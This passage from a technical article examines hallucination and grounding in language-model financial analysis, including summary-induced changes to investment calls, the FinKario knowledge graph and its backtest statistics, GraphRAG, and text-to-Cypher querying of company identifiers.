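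| What the model read the second time | Calls changed, quarterly reports | Calls changed, earnings calls |
|---|---|---|
| The same full text | 7.0% | 5.7% |
| A plain summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 24.9% |
| A summary with instructions to keep comparisons and caveats | 21.2% | 22.1% |

*Flippin’ heck* (Klement, 2026), a commentary on the study, gives somewhat higher figures for the unchanged text, about 11% for quarterly reports and 9% for earnings calls, but those are for Gemini alone. The 7.0% and 5.7% are averages over both models, and they come from comparing averages of three readings, which vary less than single readings. Two single readings of the same text disagreed about 10% of the time.

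A changed call shows only that two readings differed, and either could have been the better one, because the researchers didn't compare the calls with what the shares later did. They also told the models that they wanted the likely effect of the document and "not a full investment recommendation". The study therefore doesn't support Klement's treatment of the changed calls as hallucinations, or the claim that Gemini got the recommendation wrong for one stock in ten.

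A model's call can also change when its probabilities barely move. Suppose one reading gives a 41% chance of a rise, 39% of little change and 20% of a fall, and the next gives 39%, 41% and 20%. The call goes from bullish to neutral because two percentage points shifted from "rise" to "little change". Neither reading contains a claim about the company that could be checked against a filing.

Summaries changed calls far more often than rereading did, and the main suspected cause is missing context. Lee and colleagues broke the quarterly reports into single facts and labelled those that affect how to read a headline result, such as a comparison with last year or a warning that a gain won't recur. These made up 25% of the facts in the originals but only 9% in the summaries. Adding missing context back to summaries that had changed the call restored the original call in 37% of cases, compared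 with 16% to 19% for the same number of random or routine facts.

A summary can mislead even if every statement in it is true. If Dunmarrow's first-half profit rose 12% and its accounts say that half the rise came from selling a building, a summary that reports the 12% but omits the sale would pass a checker that looks up each claim. An investor who relies on that summary could still pay too much for the shares.

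Some of the changed investment calls trace back to an unsupported claim. On an earnings call, managers at the defence company Lockheed Martin described Golden Dome as an opportunity whose size they couldn't yet estimate. GPT-5.4-mini's summary listed it, together with munitions, as the main new source of growth. Gemini made a neutral call from the full transcript and a bullish one from this summary. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary kept the uncertainty and led to a neutral call. The changed call helped reveal the error, but the researchers had to check the transcript to learn that the summary had overstated what the managers said.

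Changing a model's instructions can also reverse its recommendation, even when the facts stay the same. *The Analyst in the Prompt* (2026) had a model read the same eight passages about a company twice, once as an investor who only buys shares and once as a short seller, who profits when the price falls. The model recommended buying in the first role, citing $15.4 billion of available funds, and selling in the second, citing $5.6 billion that the company might have to pay in a tax case. Both figures were in the passages, and an honest analyst could emphasize either.

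A call that stays the same can also be based on a false claim. If a model invents a new contract for a company whose results are already strong, it will probably remain bullish, so a test that compares only the calls will miss the error.

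## How does retrieval from a graph of company facts and events work?

Li and colleagues asked five systems about Haier Biomedical. Only the one that answered from FinKario, their graph of facts from brokers' research reports on Chinese companies, got the stock code right. In FinKario, language models draft the list of facts to look for, extract those facts from the reports, and write the final answer. Each of these steps can introduce errors, and only a few of the steps between them can catch those errors.

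Other systems answer from summaries of clusters of related facts in the graph, or have the model write a formal query that a database then runs.

### What FinKario looks for

The reports come from East Money, a Chinese financial website, and cover the six months to the end of February 2025. A program converts each report to plain text, and a cleaning step removes disclaimers, repeated legal notices and images. Any figure that appears only in a chart is therefore missing from the graph.

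The next step is a schema, a list of the kinds of fact the graph will hold. Earlier financial graphs mostly used schemas written by hand. Li and colleagues had a language model draft one from documents that describe what an analyst should cover. For the attribute graph, it used report templates by J.P. Morgan and the CFA Institute, which certifies investment analysts. It produced 11 relations: stock ticker, exchange, industry, investment rating, current share price, market value, target price, major shareholders, risks, key products, and the research firm behind the report. Share prices change daily, so even the attribute graph needs dates.

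The model took the event graph's broad categories from a University of Wisconsin text on explaining a company's results. The text lists events whose effects managers often show separately, such as strikes, product launches and currency movements. The model then added narrower types from the Financial Industry Business Ontology (FIBO), a standard vocabulary of financial terms.

| Event category | Some of its types |
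|---|---|
| Supply | capacity adjustment, market action |
| Demand | sales, consumption |
| Revenue | earnings, profit |
| Efficiency and cost | lower costs, automation |
| Strategic action | merger or acquisition, overseas expansion, spin-off |
| Technology innovation | new product, new version |
| Policy and regulation | regulatory action, licence |
| Macro | interest rates, GDP, disaster |

Most of these categories are possible reasons for a change in a company's results. The event graph is therefore the part of FinKario that could help with unsupported causes, because it stores a reason next to each result, as in the last row of the Dunmarrow graph.

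### Extracting the facts and repairing them

A language model reads each cleaned report alongside the schema and returns facts in four parts. For a stock *s*, the attribute graph is

$$G_A^{(s)} = \bigcup_{\tau \in T} \{(e_h, r, e_t, \tau)\}$$

where $e_h$ is the head entity, *r* is one of the 11 relations, $e_t$ is the tail entity and τ is the date. One such fact is that BYD, the Chinese carmaker, has the stock ticker 002594.SZ. The event graph $G_E^{(s)}$ has the same form, and the full graph for the stock is the two together.

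The instructions for attributes tell the model to return "No relevant information found" when a report doesn't mention one, which should make the model less likely to guess a missing ticker.

The instructions for events require more information. In the paper's example, a report attributes a 500% rise in the quarterly profit of Demingli, a data storage company, to manufacturers' production cuts, which pushed up prices. The model records the cuts as the subject, the rise in profit as the object, the fourth quarter of 2023 as the period, and Supply as the category, and writes a sentence explaining the link. In a real output that Li and colleagues print, the record includes its source paragraph, so a person or a program could check the stated cause against it.

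The graph stores an event's period separately from the date of the fact, which should help with the wrong-period errors common in financial answers. For example, an August report can describe second-quarter results, and the graph can hold both dates.

A three-step algorithm then repairs the extracted graph, starting by merging name variants. Li and colleagues don't give a rule for deciding which names are variants, and a wrong merge would attach one company's code to another.

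The algorithm then looks for numbers that are missing or have no unit, such as a market value of 4.20 with no "billion yuan" after it, and fills them in from Tushare, a Chinese market data service, so a wrong price that has a unit stays in the graph. The paper gives prices and market values as examples of the numbers this step covers, and no step compares tickers with Tushare. This gap is surprising because Tushare also lists Chinese companies' tickers, and a simple comparison would catch most wrong ones.

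In the last repair, the algorithm searches for placeholders such as "Extraction error", sends the original passage back to GPT-4o-mini, and replaces the placeholder with the new output. This can recover facts that the model missed. But the algorithm also treats "No relevant information was found" as a failure, although that may be the correct answer. If a report never gave a target price, asking again increases the risk that the model will make one up.

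The main text describes this stage as correcting erroneous information, but the algorithm only repairs facts that are visibly incomplete. A wrong but plausible ticker would pass through all three steps uncorrected.

The finished graph has 305,360 entities and 210,328 triples. An earlier version of the paper gave the same number of entities but only 9,625 triples. Each triple joins at most two entities, so the graph must have at least 95,000 disconnected pieces, unless some entities were counted more than once. Retrieval can only follow existing links, so many facts probably have few neighbours to add context.

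### From a question about BYD to an answer

The paper's worked example is a question dated 1 September 2024 that asks whether BYD's shares will rise or fall in the following week.

Before anyone asks a question, an encoder Φ turns every entity and relation in the repaired graph $G'$ into a vector, and a function ρ turns the whole graph into one more:

$$Z_{\text{local}} = \Phi(G'), \qquad g_{\text{global}} = \rho(G')$$

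These go into a vector database, $\mathbb{V}$. When the question *q* arrives, a language model turns it into a vector too, $h_q = \Psi(q)$. The database scores each stored vector *v* by its inner product with $h_q$, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. The stored vectors all have the same length, so a higher score means a vector's direction is closer to the question's.

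The search has a coarse stage and a fine stage:

$$\mathbb{V}_{\text{coarse}} = R_{\text{coarse}}(h_q, \mathbb{V}, k_c)$$

$$\mathbb{V}_{\text{fine}} = R_{\text{fine}}(h_q, \mathbb{V}_{\text{coarse}}, k_f)$$

The coarse search returns the $k_c$ best matches among stocks and dates, which here are BYD and 1 September 2024. The fine search covers only the part of the graph around those matches and returns the $k_f$ entities closest to the question, such as BYD's industry, market value, rating and price. Li and colleagues don't report the values of $k_c$ and $k_f$, although these determine how much of the graph the final model receives.

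The model needs text rather than vectors, so a lookup turns the results back into the nodes and edges they stand for:

$$G_{\text{sub}} = \text{Mapping}(\mathbb{V}_{\text{fine}}), \qquad G_{\text{sub}} \subseteq G'$$

The search and the lookup only select stored facts, so they can't invent any, but they can select the wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini then receives the question $q$ and the selected subgraph $G_{\text{sub}}$ and writes the answer, $y = \text{LLM}(q, G_{\text{sub}})$.

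For BYD, the graph holds the ticker 002594.SZ, the Shenzhen exchange, several car models and a "Recommend" rating. It also links BYD to companies in the same industry, such as the rival carmaker Seres, based on industry and index lists from the data firm Wind. An event dated 29 August 2024, categorized as strategic action, records a change in BYD's sales mix, with more overseas business and growing revenue in the second quarter.

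The system answers that the shares will rise, with a confidence score of 8. It gives the correct code and three reasons: the share price is well below the brokers' target of 438 yuan, BYD is stronger than its rivals Seres and Changan, and its overseas investment should raise profits.

The code is the best supported part of this answer, because the ticker is one of the 11 relations and the model only has to copy it. The reasons are harder to trace to the graph:

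- **The price.** The answer puts the current share price between 290.31 and 293.19 yuan, while the paper's drawing of the graph around that date seems to show 234.85 yuan. Li and colleagues may have put the two figures together from different runs. If not, the system used a price from the wrong date.
- **The rivals.** The answer claims that BYD has stronger profitability and cash flow than Seres and Changan. None of the 11 attribute relations covers profit or cash flow, so only events about all three companies could support the comparison. Without them, it came from the model's memory.
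- **The overseas sales.** The event describes revenue that BYD had already earned, but the answer predicts higher profits. A broker may have made that prediction. If not, the model added it.

Getting the right identifier therefore depends on the coarse search finding the right company and on the ticker fact attached to that company. The coarse search is less reliable because it matches by similarity. BYD Electronic, a subsidiary with its own Hong Kong listing, has a name very similar to its parent's, and the date 1 September 2023 closely resembles 1 September 2024. Searching company filings by exact words found evidence from the right year more often than searching by meaning did, so exact filters on company and date would probably be safer here too.

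Adding related companies also gives the model more stock codes. The paper's diagram includes 600030.SH, the code of CITIC Securities, which is both a broker that writes reports and a listed company.

The subgraph and the stored source paragraphs could prevent unsupported claims, but only if something makes the model use them. FinKario has no step that compares the finished answer with the subgraph, so the model can mix retrieved facts with ones from its training.

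### Answering from summaries of clusters

*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) introduced Microsoft's GraphRAG, which is built for broad questions about a whole collection of documents. An investor might ask which risks keep coming up across a thousand broker reports. No single passage answers that, so fetching the few passages most similar to the question doesn't work well.

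A language model first reads the documents in short passages and extracts entities, relationships and factual claims, each with a short description. The model finds fewer entities in long passages, so the program then prompts it to check for any it missed and add them. Entities with exactly the same name become one node.

The Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding groups in networks, then divides the graph into clusters whose nodes have many links to one another. It keeps splitting these clusters until none can be divided further. A language model writes a report on each of the smallest clusters and uses these reports to help write the ones for larger clusters. All of this happens before anyone asks a question.

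When a question arrives, the program shuffles the cluster reports and splits them into batches. The model writes a partial answer from each batch and scores its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The program drops any answer that scores 0 and passes the rest to the model, starting with the highest-scoring, until it reaches a length limit. The model then combines them into a final answer.

None of these steps protects identifiers well. Edge and colleagues illustrate the extraction with a passage about NeoChip, an invented chipmaker with the symbol NC, whose shares have just begun trading. The extracted descriptions cover its products, former owner and stock market debut but omit the symbol. Matching names exactly avoids merging two different companies, but it would leave "BYD" and "BYD Inc." as separate nodes. Edge and colleagues say that duplicates usually end up in the same cluster. That may be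 enough for a summary of themes, but it doesn't ensure that an identifier stays with its company.

GraphRAG does more to prevent unsupported claims. The instructions for its cluster reports tell the model to cite supporting records by number for each point and to leave out anything without supporting evidence. But a language model also generates the records. The NeoChip passage says that Quantum Systems bought NeoChip in 2016. The relationship extracted from it adds that Quantum Systems owned NeoChip until NeoChip went public. The passage doesn't say this, and a parent company can keep most of a subsidiary's shares after a listing. A report that repeated the ownership claim and cited this record would follow the instructions, but the claim would still be unsupported by the passage.

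The text is also rewritten several times, from the passage to the extracted description, the cluster report, the partial answer and the final answer. Each rewrite can drop a date or a caveat, and the earlier study of summaries found that caveats are often lost.

Edge and colleagues tested the system on podcast transcripts and news articles. A language model acting as judge rated its answers more comprehensive and varied than those from text retrieval, but less direct. The researchers didn't compare how often the systems' answers contained made-up information, and noted this as a limitation.

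For a question about one company, GraphRAG has a separate mode called local search, which draws on a few closely matching documents. Microsoft's *Introducing DRIFT Search* recommends it when the answer lies in a few passages. DRIFT search combines the two modes. Microsoft's *DRIFT Search* documentation describes a system that drafts a broad answer and follow-up questions from the most relevant cluster reports, then uses local search to look for details. For a question like the one about BYD, the cluster reports might bring in other carmakers, and local search would have to supply the figures and the code.

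### Translating the question into a query

A database can also directly answer questions written in a formal language such as Cypher. A query describes a pattern of nodes and edges, and the database returns everything that matches it. The language model translates the user's question into a query, so it doesn't need to supply the answer itself.

Liang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *NAT-NL2GQL*, built a test from a graph of Chinese stocks, funds and managers. One of its question templates asks for a stock's code. For a company called Huaqiang Technology, the query would be:

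```
MATCH (s:stock{name:'Huaqiang Technology'}) RETURN s.stock.code
```

The database finds the stock with that name and returns its code field. Because no model writes the digits, this is the safest of the three designs for identifiers, as long as the field is correct and the name matches.

The names in a question often don't match those in the database. In one test question, the user writes only "Huaqiang", but the stored name is "Huaqiang Technology", so several systems that copied "Huaqiang" into the query found nothing. Liang and colleagues added a step that replaces any name without an exact match with the most similar name in the database. Their full system returned the right result for 86.25% of the questions, compared with 38.08% for GPT-4o with four examples in its prompt. Most of that gap came from training a model on this kind of query. Without the stage that includes name matching,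 the score fell to 80.06%.

The most similar name isn't always the one the user meant. Shenzhen Huaqiang (000062.SZ) and Huaqiang Technology (688151.SH) are different listed companies, and an investor who writes "Huaqiang" could mean either. A program that silently picks one could return a real stock code from the database for the wrong company. It could avoid this by asking the user which company they meant.

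Some graphs label companies with internal codes, and a model can invent those just as it invents tickers. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *KG2Cypher*, tested this on the private graphs of the Korean internet company Naver. They scored the overlap between returned and correct answers from 0 to 1. On questions about broadcast programmes, the model gpt-oss-120B wrote queries that ran, but with only rules and examples in its prompt it scored below 0.01. It picked wrong relations, made up internal codes and used the wrong formats. When the prompt included the correct relations and codes, the score rose to 0.71.

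In practice nobody can supply the correct codes in advance, so a search service finds likely candidates and the model chooses among them. Choi and colleagues trained a small model to do this, which raised the score on questions about companies from 0.70 to 0.92.

*From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a system for ordinary financial databases whose tables cover more than 20 million entities and identify companies only by number. Before the model writes a query, a separate service called Kensho Link matches the company's name or ticker to the right number. The program then gives the model that number as a fixed condition, so the model doesn't choose it. The same could be done for a graph, since the matching happens before any query is written.

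### When a query runs but gives the wrong answer

A query with a syntax error produces an error message, so a program can catch it and ask the model to try again. But many faulty queries run without an error. *CypherGuard* (Chen, Ozsoy and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about how many countries Germany has diplomatic relations with. The database stores each relationship twice, once in each direction, so a query that ignores direction returns double the correct number.

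If a financial graph stored "competes with" in both directions, a query for the number of Dunmarrow's competitors could return twice the true figure. The answer would look well supported because it came from the database.

Other faulty queries return nothing, such as one that follows a link in the wrong direction or looks for "lincoln" when the database holds "Lincoln". When a result is empty, CypherGuard tries reversing the link and, if that fails, has the model rewrite the query. It also uses the database's structure to correct some faults before running the query, and gives the model a set of rules drawn from earlier mistakes. On 2,348 questions about seven graphs, it returned the right answer 88.5% of the time, compared with about 63% for the same model without these additions.

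An empty result can also be correct, because the graph may not contain the fact. The system then has to report that it found nothing. *Detecting Knowledge Inconsistencies Across Text, Tables, and Knowledge Graphs* (2026) examined 15 failed attempts to query Wikidata, a public knowledge graph, and found that the model had sometimes answered from memory. In investment analysis, that would bring back the hallucinated figures the graph was meant to prevent.

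In the last step, a language model usually writes the answer. In *Knowledge Graph Construction for Stock Markets with LLM-Based Explainable Reasoning*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2025) built a graph of 2,879 listed Korean companies. They took the names and codes from the Korea Exchange's data service, so no model had to extract them from text. GPT-4.1 turns a question into a query, the database runs it, and GPT-4.1 then writes an answer from the question, the query and the results. The paper gives worked examples but no error rates.

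In one example, the user asks for a comparison of Samsung Electronics (005930) and SK Hynix (000660) over 2023, 2024 and 2025. The question already contains both codes, so it doesn't test whether the system can find a company's code from its name. According to the paper, the query finds SK Hynix by following a "competes with" link, but the printed query contains no such link and just looks up the two codes. Readers can spot this discrepancy because they can inspect the query, which is an advantage over similarity search.

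According to the answer, Samsung's results declined slightly in 2025 after a strong 2024. But the paper appeared at a conference in November 2025, before either company could have reported a full year, so the 2025 figures must be forecasts or cover only part of the year. If they cover only part, the missing months could explain the decline. The trend would be unsupported even if the database returned every number correctly.

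## What did the FinKario test show about grounding?

Li and colleagues conclude that retrieval from FinKario "reduces hallucination risk", but they didn't measure hallucination. Their main experiment was a backtest, a calculation of what an investor would have earned by following a system's recommendations in the past. Their only evidence on stock codes is the single question about Haier Biomedical.

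The backtest could still be indirect evidence about grounding, because a system with better facts might pick better shares. Whether it is depends on whether false claims would have lowered the trading results, and on how much of the results could be due to chance.

### Trading on the signals

The test covers Chinese shares from 28 August 2024 to 7 March 2025, just over 27 weeks. GPT-4o-mini produced FinKario's signals. The strategy does not bet on prices falling. After a buy signal, it buys the share at the next trading day's closing price and sells it at the close on the last trading day of the following week. For example, a signal on a Monday leads to a purchase on Tuesday and a sale on Friday of the next week.

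The annualised return is the gain over the test converted to a yearly rate, as if growth had continued at the same pace. FinKario's was 2.633, or 263% a year, which works out to a gain of roughly 95% over the 27 weeks.

The Sharpe ratio compares return with volatility, which is how much the weekly returns vary. Analysts usually subtract the return on a safe asset first, but Li and colleagues divide the annualised return by the annualised volatility without doing so, which gives FinKario a ratio of 4.926. Directional accuracy is the share of signals that correctly predicted whether the price would rise or fall.

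The table compares FinKario with some of the alternatives. The last two columns include a trading cost of 0.5% on each purchase and each sale.

| | Annualised return | Sharpe ratio | Accuracy | Return after costs | Sharpe after costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinKario | 263% | 4.926 | 58.1% | 122% | 2.274 |
| Guolian-Minsheng, the most accurate broker | 201% | 3.108 | 57.5% | 75% | 1.201 |
| Stock-Chain | 118% | 0.971 | 54.6% | 28% | 0.240 |
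| GPT-4o-mini with passages from brokers' reports | 34% | 0.932 | 55.9% | −21% | −0.589 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 35% | 0.944 | 47.1% | −20% | −0.547 |
| CSI 500, an index of mid-sized companies | 65% | 1.894 | | | |

FinKario had the highest return, Sharpe ratio and accuracy of all the systems, indices and brokers in the paper. It stayed ahead after trading costs, which left most of the competing strategies with a loss.

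Trading costs reduced the final value after a year by about 39% for FinKario, which had 689 signals, and by about 41% for both Stock-Chain, with 390, and the finance model FinMA, with 8,211. These figures don't support Li and colleagues' suggestion that FinKario's small number of signals helps to limit its costs. The reductions are close to what any strategy would lose by selling everything and buying again each week, if each round of trading cost 1%.

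### A wrong stock code would not have lowered the score

As Li and colleagues describe the backtest, the program already knows which stock each signal is for, so the trade doesn't depend on the stock code the model writes. If the model had given Haier Biomedical a building contractor's code and predicted a rise, the strategy would still have bought Haier Biomedical.

The test also would not have penalized invented reasons. Its trading rules use only the prediction, so an answer that credits a rise to a contract nobody signed earns the same return as one that gives the real cause. Because a prediction based on a made-up input can match the market by coincidence, the Spanish regulators' study, *Large Language Models and Stock Investing*, scored the models' reasoning separately from their returns.

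There is also evidence that a model's explanation can have little to do with its trades. In *CLQT* (Qu and Chen, 2026), language models managed simulated portfolios of American shares for a year and then for four weeks on live data. In both settings, the models' allocations often departed from their written analysis. The model with the best scores for its decision process did not have the highest Sharpe ratio.

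FinKario's most relevant result comes from an ablation, a test that removes one part of a system to see what changes. Removing the attribute graph, which holds the stock codes, lowered the return from 263% to 223% and the Sharpe ratio from 4.926 to 4.691. Accuracy fell proportionally more, from 58.1% to 43.3%.

A version of FinKario that was wrong more often than right still earned 223% a year. This is possible when the winners gain much more than the losers lose. For example, if four of ten equal holdings rise 12% and the other six fall 2%, the portfolio gains 3.6%. Higher accuracy did not always mean higher profit among the brokers either. Caixin was right on 45.5% of its signals and earned 163%, while KaiYuan was right on 55.2% and earned 18%.

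A few large winners can therefore decide the result. Zhang (2026), in *Unanimously Bullish*, found this in a record of daily calls on 24 large American stocks. One policy that combined several language models beat the Nasdaq-100 by a wide margin, but most of that advantage came from two chipmakers, Micron and AMD. Li and colleagues don't report FinKario's return by stock.

The fall in accuracy could mean that the attribute graph supplies useful facts, but it doesn't show that the ticker codes in particular helped. The brokers' ratings and target prices in the same graph are much more likely than a ticker to help a model predict next week's price.

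### Whether 58.1% is better than 55.9%

If the accuracy figure covers the 689 signals, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.581 \times 0.419}{689}} \approx 0.019$$

and the 95% interval runs from about 0.544 to 0.618. It includes both GPT-4o-mini with passages from brokers' reports (0.559) and Guolian-Minsheng (0.575).

Li and colleagues don't state how they calculated accuracy, but they seem to have divided correct signals by each strategy's total number of signals. FinKario's accuracy equals 400 correct signals out of 689, and Guolian-Minsheng's equals 401 out of 697. Of the seven strategies listed with fewer than 1,000 signals, only the broker SOOCHOW's accuracy doesn't match a whole number of correct signals.

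The true interval is wider, because the formula treats the signals as independent. Shares tend to rise and fall together, and FinKario's picks were concentrated in electrical equipment, semiconductors and healthcare. A standard correction for a group of *m* signals whose outcomes have an average correlation ρ is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $n_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of independent signals that would carry as much information. Zhang uses this formula for three language models judging the same stock. Their errors had a correlation of 0.96, so the three models were worth 1.03 independent ones.

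FinKario gave about 26 signals a week. If we assume a correlation of only 0.1 between their outcomes, each week's signals would be equivalent to about seven independent ones. All 689 signals would be equivalent to about 200, and the confidence interval would run from roughly 0.51 to 0.65.

Even so, 58.1% is probably better than picking stocks at random. Four models (FinMA, GPT-4o-mini, DISC-FinLLM and XuanYuan-6B) gave thousands of signals each and were right between 47.1% and 47.9% of the time. With that many signals, they were probably recommending most of the stocks they saw, so their accuracy should be close to the proportion of stocks that rose.

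Most of the improvement over that level came from giving the model any evidence. Passages from brokers' reports raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 47.1% to 55.9%. FinKario's graph and retrieval added another 2.2 percentage points. That gain is about one standard error of the difference between the two systems, even if every signal were independent.

### Other ways of searching the same graph

Li and colleagues also changed the knowledge that the model received and the method that searched it, with GPT-4o-mini throughout.

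| What the model answered from | Annualised return | Sharpe ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinKario graph, FinKario's own retrieval | 263% | 4.926 | 58.1% |
| FinKario graph, LightRAG | 82% | 1.313 | 49.5% |
| FinKario graph, GraphRAG | 34% | 0.915 | 47.1% |
| FinKario graph, ordinary vector retrieval | 38% | 0.758 | 41.3% |
| FinKario without the event graph | 39% | 0.903 | 47.4% |
| HiDy, an open financial knowledge base | 46% | 1.353 | 45.5% |
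| Passages from brokers' reports | 34% | 0.932 | 55.9% |

LightRAG builds on GraphRAG and needs less compute. The model was less accurate with either method than with plain passages from the reports, even though both methods used the graph built from such reports. Storing the facts as triples therefore didn't improve predictions by itself. Any advantage came from the way FinKario selects and combines them.

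If the researchers chose the two unreported settings of FinKario's search by looking at results from the test period, the comparison favours FinKario, because some settings will do well by luck. Nothing in the paper suggests they did, but the problem is common. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies of language models in trading, not including FinKario. It describes a system called FinMem, whose developers chose the attitude to risk that gave the highest return during the test itself. None of the 18 studies corrected for trying many configurations.

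Removing the event graph reduced the return far more than removing the attribute graph. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that events matter most for prediction, which is plausible, since share prices react to news rather than to a company's industry code. It could also mean that the events led the model to pick a few shares that happened to soar. The paper gives one result for each variant, with no repeated runs, so it doesn't show how much the figures would vary if GPT-4o-mini answered the same questions again.

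### Twenty-seven weeks of returns

The return and the Sharpe ratio are even less certain than the accuracy. Lo (2002), in *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios*, showed that a Sharpe ratio is an estimate with a measurable error, and that the usual way of annualizing it can mislead.

FinKario's ratio of 4.926 is also high partly because of how Li and colleagues calculate it. The usual method divides the average weekly return by the weekly volatility and multiplies by the square root of 52. They divide a compound yearly return instead, and compounding inflates very high returns. Working back from the published figures, FinKario gained about 2.8% in an average week, with a weekly volatility of 7.4%:

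$$\frac{0.028}{0.074} \times \sqrt{52} \approx 2.7$$

For independent, normally distributed returns, the standard error of a weekly Sharpe ratio *S* over *n* weeks is about $\sqrt{(1 + S^2/2)/n}$. With 27 weeks, the annualized standard error is 1.4, so the 95% interval for the annualized ratio runs from about zero to 5.5.

The same calculation gives about 1.8 for FinKario after costs and 1.6 for buying and holding the CSI 500, so FinKario's return relative to risk was only slightly better than the index's. But its return after costs was 122%, almost twice the index's.

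Researchers who work with longer records are more cautious. *Macro Economists in the Machine* (2026), a study of language models that choose commodity funds, describes its sample of 124 weekly returns as short and treats its comparisons of Sharpe ratios as indicative only. In the review by Xu and colleagues, ten studies used real market prices and gave complete dates, and eight of those had no continuous test as long as a year.

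Longer tests have tended to shrink the advantage. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) extended earlier tests of language-model strategies to as much as two decades of prices. Buying and holding was among the best strategies for most of the stocks, and the language-model systems had a clear lead only on Tesla.

The short test has the advantage of starting well after GPT-4o-mini's training data end in October 2023, so the model can't have memorised these prices. A backtest on an earlier period could reward memory of what happened to a share. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) describes this as a problem for the whole field, because long backtests are misleading due to memorised outcomes, and the period after a model's training is too short to support firm conclusions.

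Later information could still have reached the model through the graph. FinKario matches dates by similarity, and the paper describes no rule that excludes later facts, so a question about 1 September could retrieve a price or rating from 15 September. The repair step could also fill in a missing price from a later day. These possibilities don't prove that a leak occurred.

The cost test is also incomplete. Xu and colleagues note that a commission doesn't account for the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of an order on the price, or unfilled orders. Chinese exchanges limit how far a share's price can move in a day, so during the surge of late September 2024, a buyer might not have been able to get a rapidly rising share at its closing price.

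### Figures that don't agree

Several numbers in the paper conflict with one another. The conflicts don't change the ranking, but they make the smaller differences harder to trust.

- **The event graph.** The text gives a return of 0.336 and a Sharpe ratio of 0.932 without the event graph, while the table gives 0.386 and 0.903. The figures in the text are those of the row for brokers' reports, so someone probably copied the wrong line.
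- **The Sortino ratio.** This variant of the Sharpe ratio counts only losses as risk. The text gives 18.717 and the table 18.171. The table is probably right, because the stated improvement of 113.2% over the runner-up matches its figure.
- **The runner-up.** The text puts FinKario's Sharpe ratio 58.1% above the next best. That leaves out Caixin, which appears only in the appendix. Compared with Caixin's 3.816, the lead is 29%.
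- **The worst loss.** The text describes FinKario's retrieval as better on all metrics than the other methods for searching the graph. Its largest fall from a peak was 17.2%, the worst of the four.
- **The retrieval gain.** The paper puts the average accuracy gain over other retrieval methods at 12.70%. This is a difference in percentage points, and it matches only the two methods in the 2025 version. Adding GraphRAG, as the 2026 version does, makes it 12.1.

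The abstract also mixes two kinds of percentage. FinKario's accuracy is 18.81% higher than the average for financial language models in relative terms, but about nine percentage points higher in absolute terms (58.1% compared with 48.9%).

The largest discrepancy is in the number of triples in the graph, which Li and colleagues put at 9,625 in August 2025 and 210,328 in the conference version of July 2026. The first figure may have been a mistake or a count of something else, because if all 305,360 entities are distinct, 9,625 triples would leave at least 286,000 of them with no link. If the graph really grew 22-fold, it's odd that the return, Sharpe ratio and accuracy all stayed the same to three decimal places.

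### The case for FinKario

FinKario came first on return, Sharpe ratio and accuracy against language models with and without financial training, and against the published recommendations of 26 brokers. It also beat three other retrieval methods that used the same graph and model. Its accuracy was 11.0 percentage points higher than GraphRAG's and 8.6 points higher than LightRAG's. These leads are several times larger than its lead over plain text retrieval, so they are less likely to be due to chance, although the paper doesn't report how many signals those two methods gave.

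The researchers also extended the backtest by 13 weeks, to 6 June 2025. This period includes the sharp fall in Chinese shares in early April, after the United States announced new tariffs, so it was a harder test than one in a rising market. They report that FinKario stayed ahead throughout, but they show this only in a chart, without a table of returns, Sharpe ratios or accuracy. The paper's stated collection of reports ends on 28 February, and it doesn't describe the reports behind the later signals.

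The FinKario paper names two main limitations. The system reads only text, so it misses figures in tables and charts and patterns in price data. The experiments also use mostly Chinese material. The paper adds that the system was not designed or validated for real trading.

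## Does graph retrieval beat ordinary text retrieval on financial questions?

Grading both methods' answers to the same financial questions is a better comparison than trading returns, because a profitable prediction can rest on a false claim. Researchers who have done this disagree about which method is better. Graph retrieval tends to do best when a question requires linking facts from several filings or companies, and its advantage shrinks or disappears when one passage holds the answer. Some of its wins also have other explanations, such as better labels on the passages, more text for the model to read, or a weak text-retrieval system for comparison.

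*HybridRAG* (2024) retrieved evidence from both a graph and a text index. According to Sarin, Singh and Mehta (2026) in *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs*, it gave better answers than either method alone, though Mehta worked on both papers. Sahai and colleagues (2024) also reported gains on questions spanning several financial documents. In *FinReflectKG*, Arun, Harsh and colleagues (2025) consider that study limited in scale, with 111 questions about 18 reports.

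### One fact in one place

*When to use Graphs in RAG* (2025), a general comparison, describes text retrieval as strong at finding separate facts quickly and graph retrieval as better suited to connected information. There is little evidence on whether text retrieval has that strength on financial questions.

Bastakoti, Bhetwal and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-Augmented Retrieval for Cross-Entity Financial Sentiment Analysis*, built a graph of 59 entities from 255 news articles about ten big American stocks, including Apple and Nvidia. GPT-4o-mini answered 100 questions twice, once with text retrieval and once with graph retrieval. Text retrieval gave it the five passages closest to the question. Graph retrieval also began with five passages, then followed links to related companies and added up to two passages about each.

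Bastakoti and colleagues checked the answers and evidence in more detail for seven questions about a single company. The evidence supported 98% of the claims with text retrieval and 95% with the graph, no real difference on so few questions. The retrieved passages covered 88% of the reference answer with text retrieval but only 76% with the graph. They attribute this drop to extra companies diluting the evidence. But adding passages can't remove existing ones, so unless the two searches started from different passages, the drop probably comes from noise in the grading.

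The main result favoring graph retrieval comes from FinanceBench, a public set of questions about American company filings. Barry and colleagues tested graph retrieval on it in 2025, and Sarin and colleagues credit that work with reducing both hallucinations and the amount of text the model had to read. Most FinanceBench questions need only one document, and *HC-RAG* (Chen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) classes just 12% as involving several.

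A stock code is the clearest example of a single fact, but none of these studies counted how often graph or text retrieval returned the wrong code. A model can copy the code from a passage that gives it next to the company's name as easily as from a graph. The bigger risk is that the search returns a passage about a different company, and that risk grows when a question names several companies.

### Several linked facts

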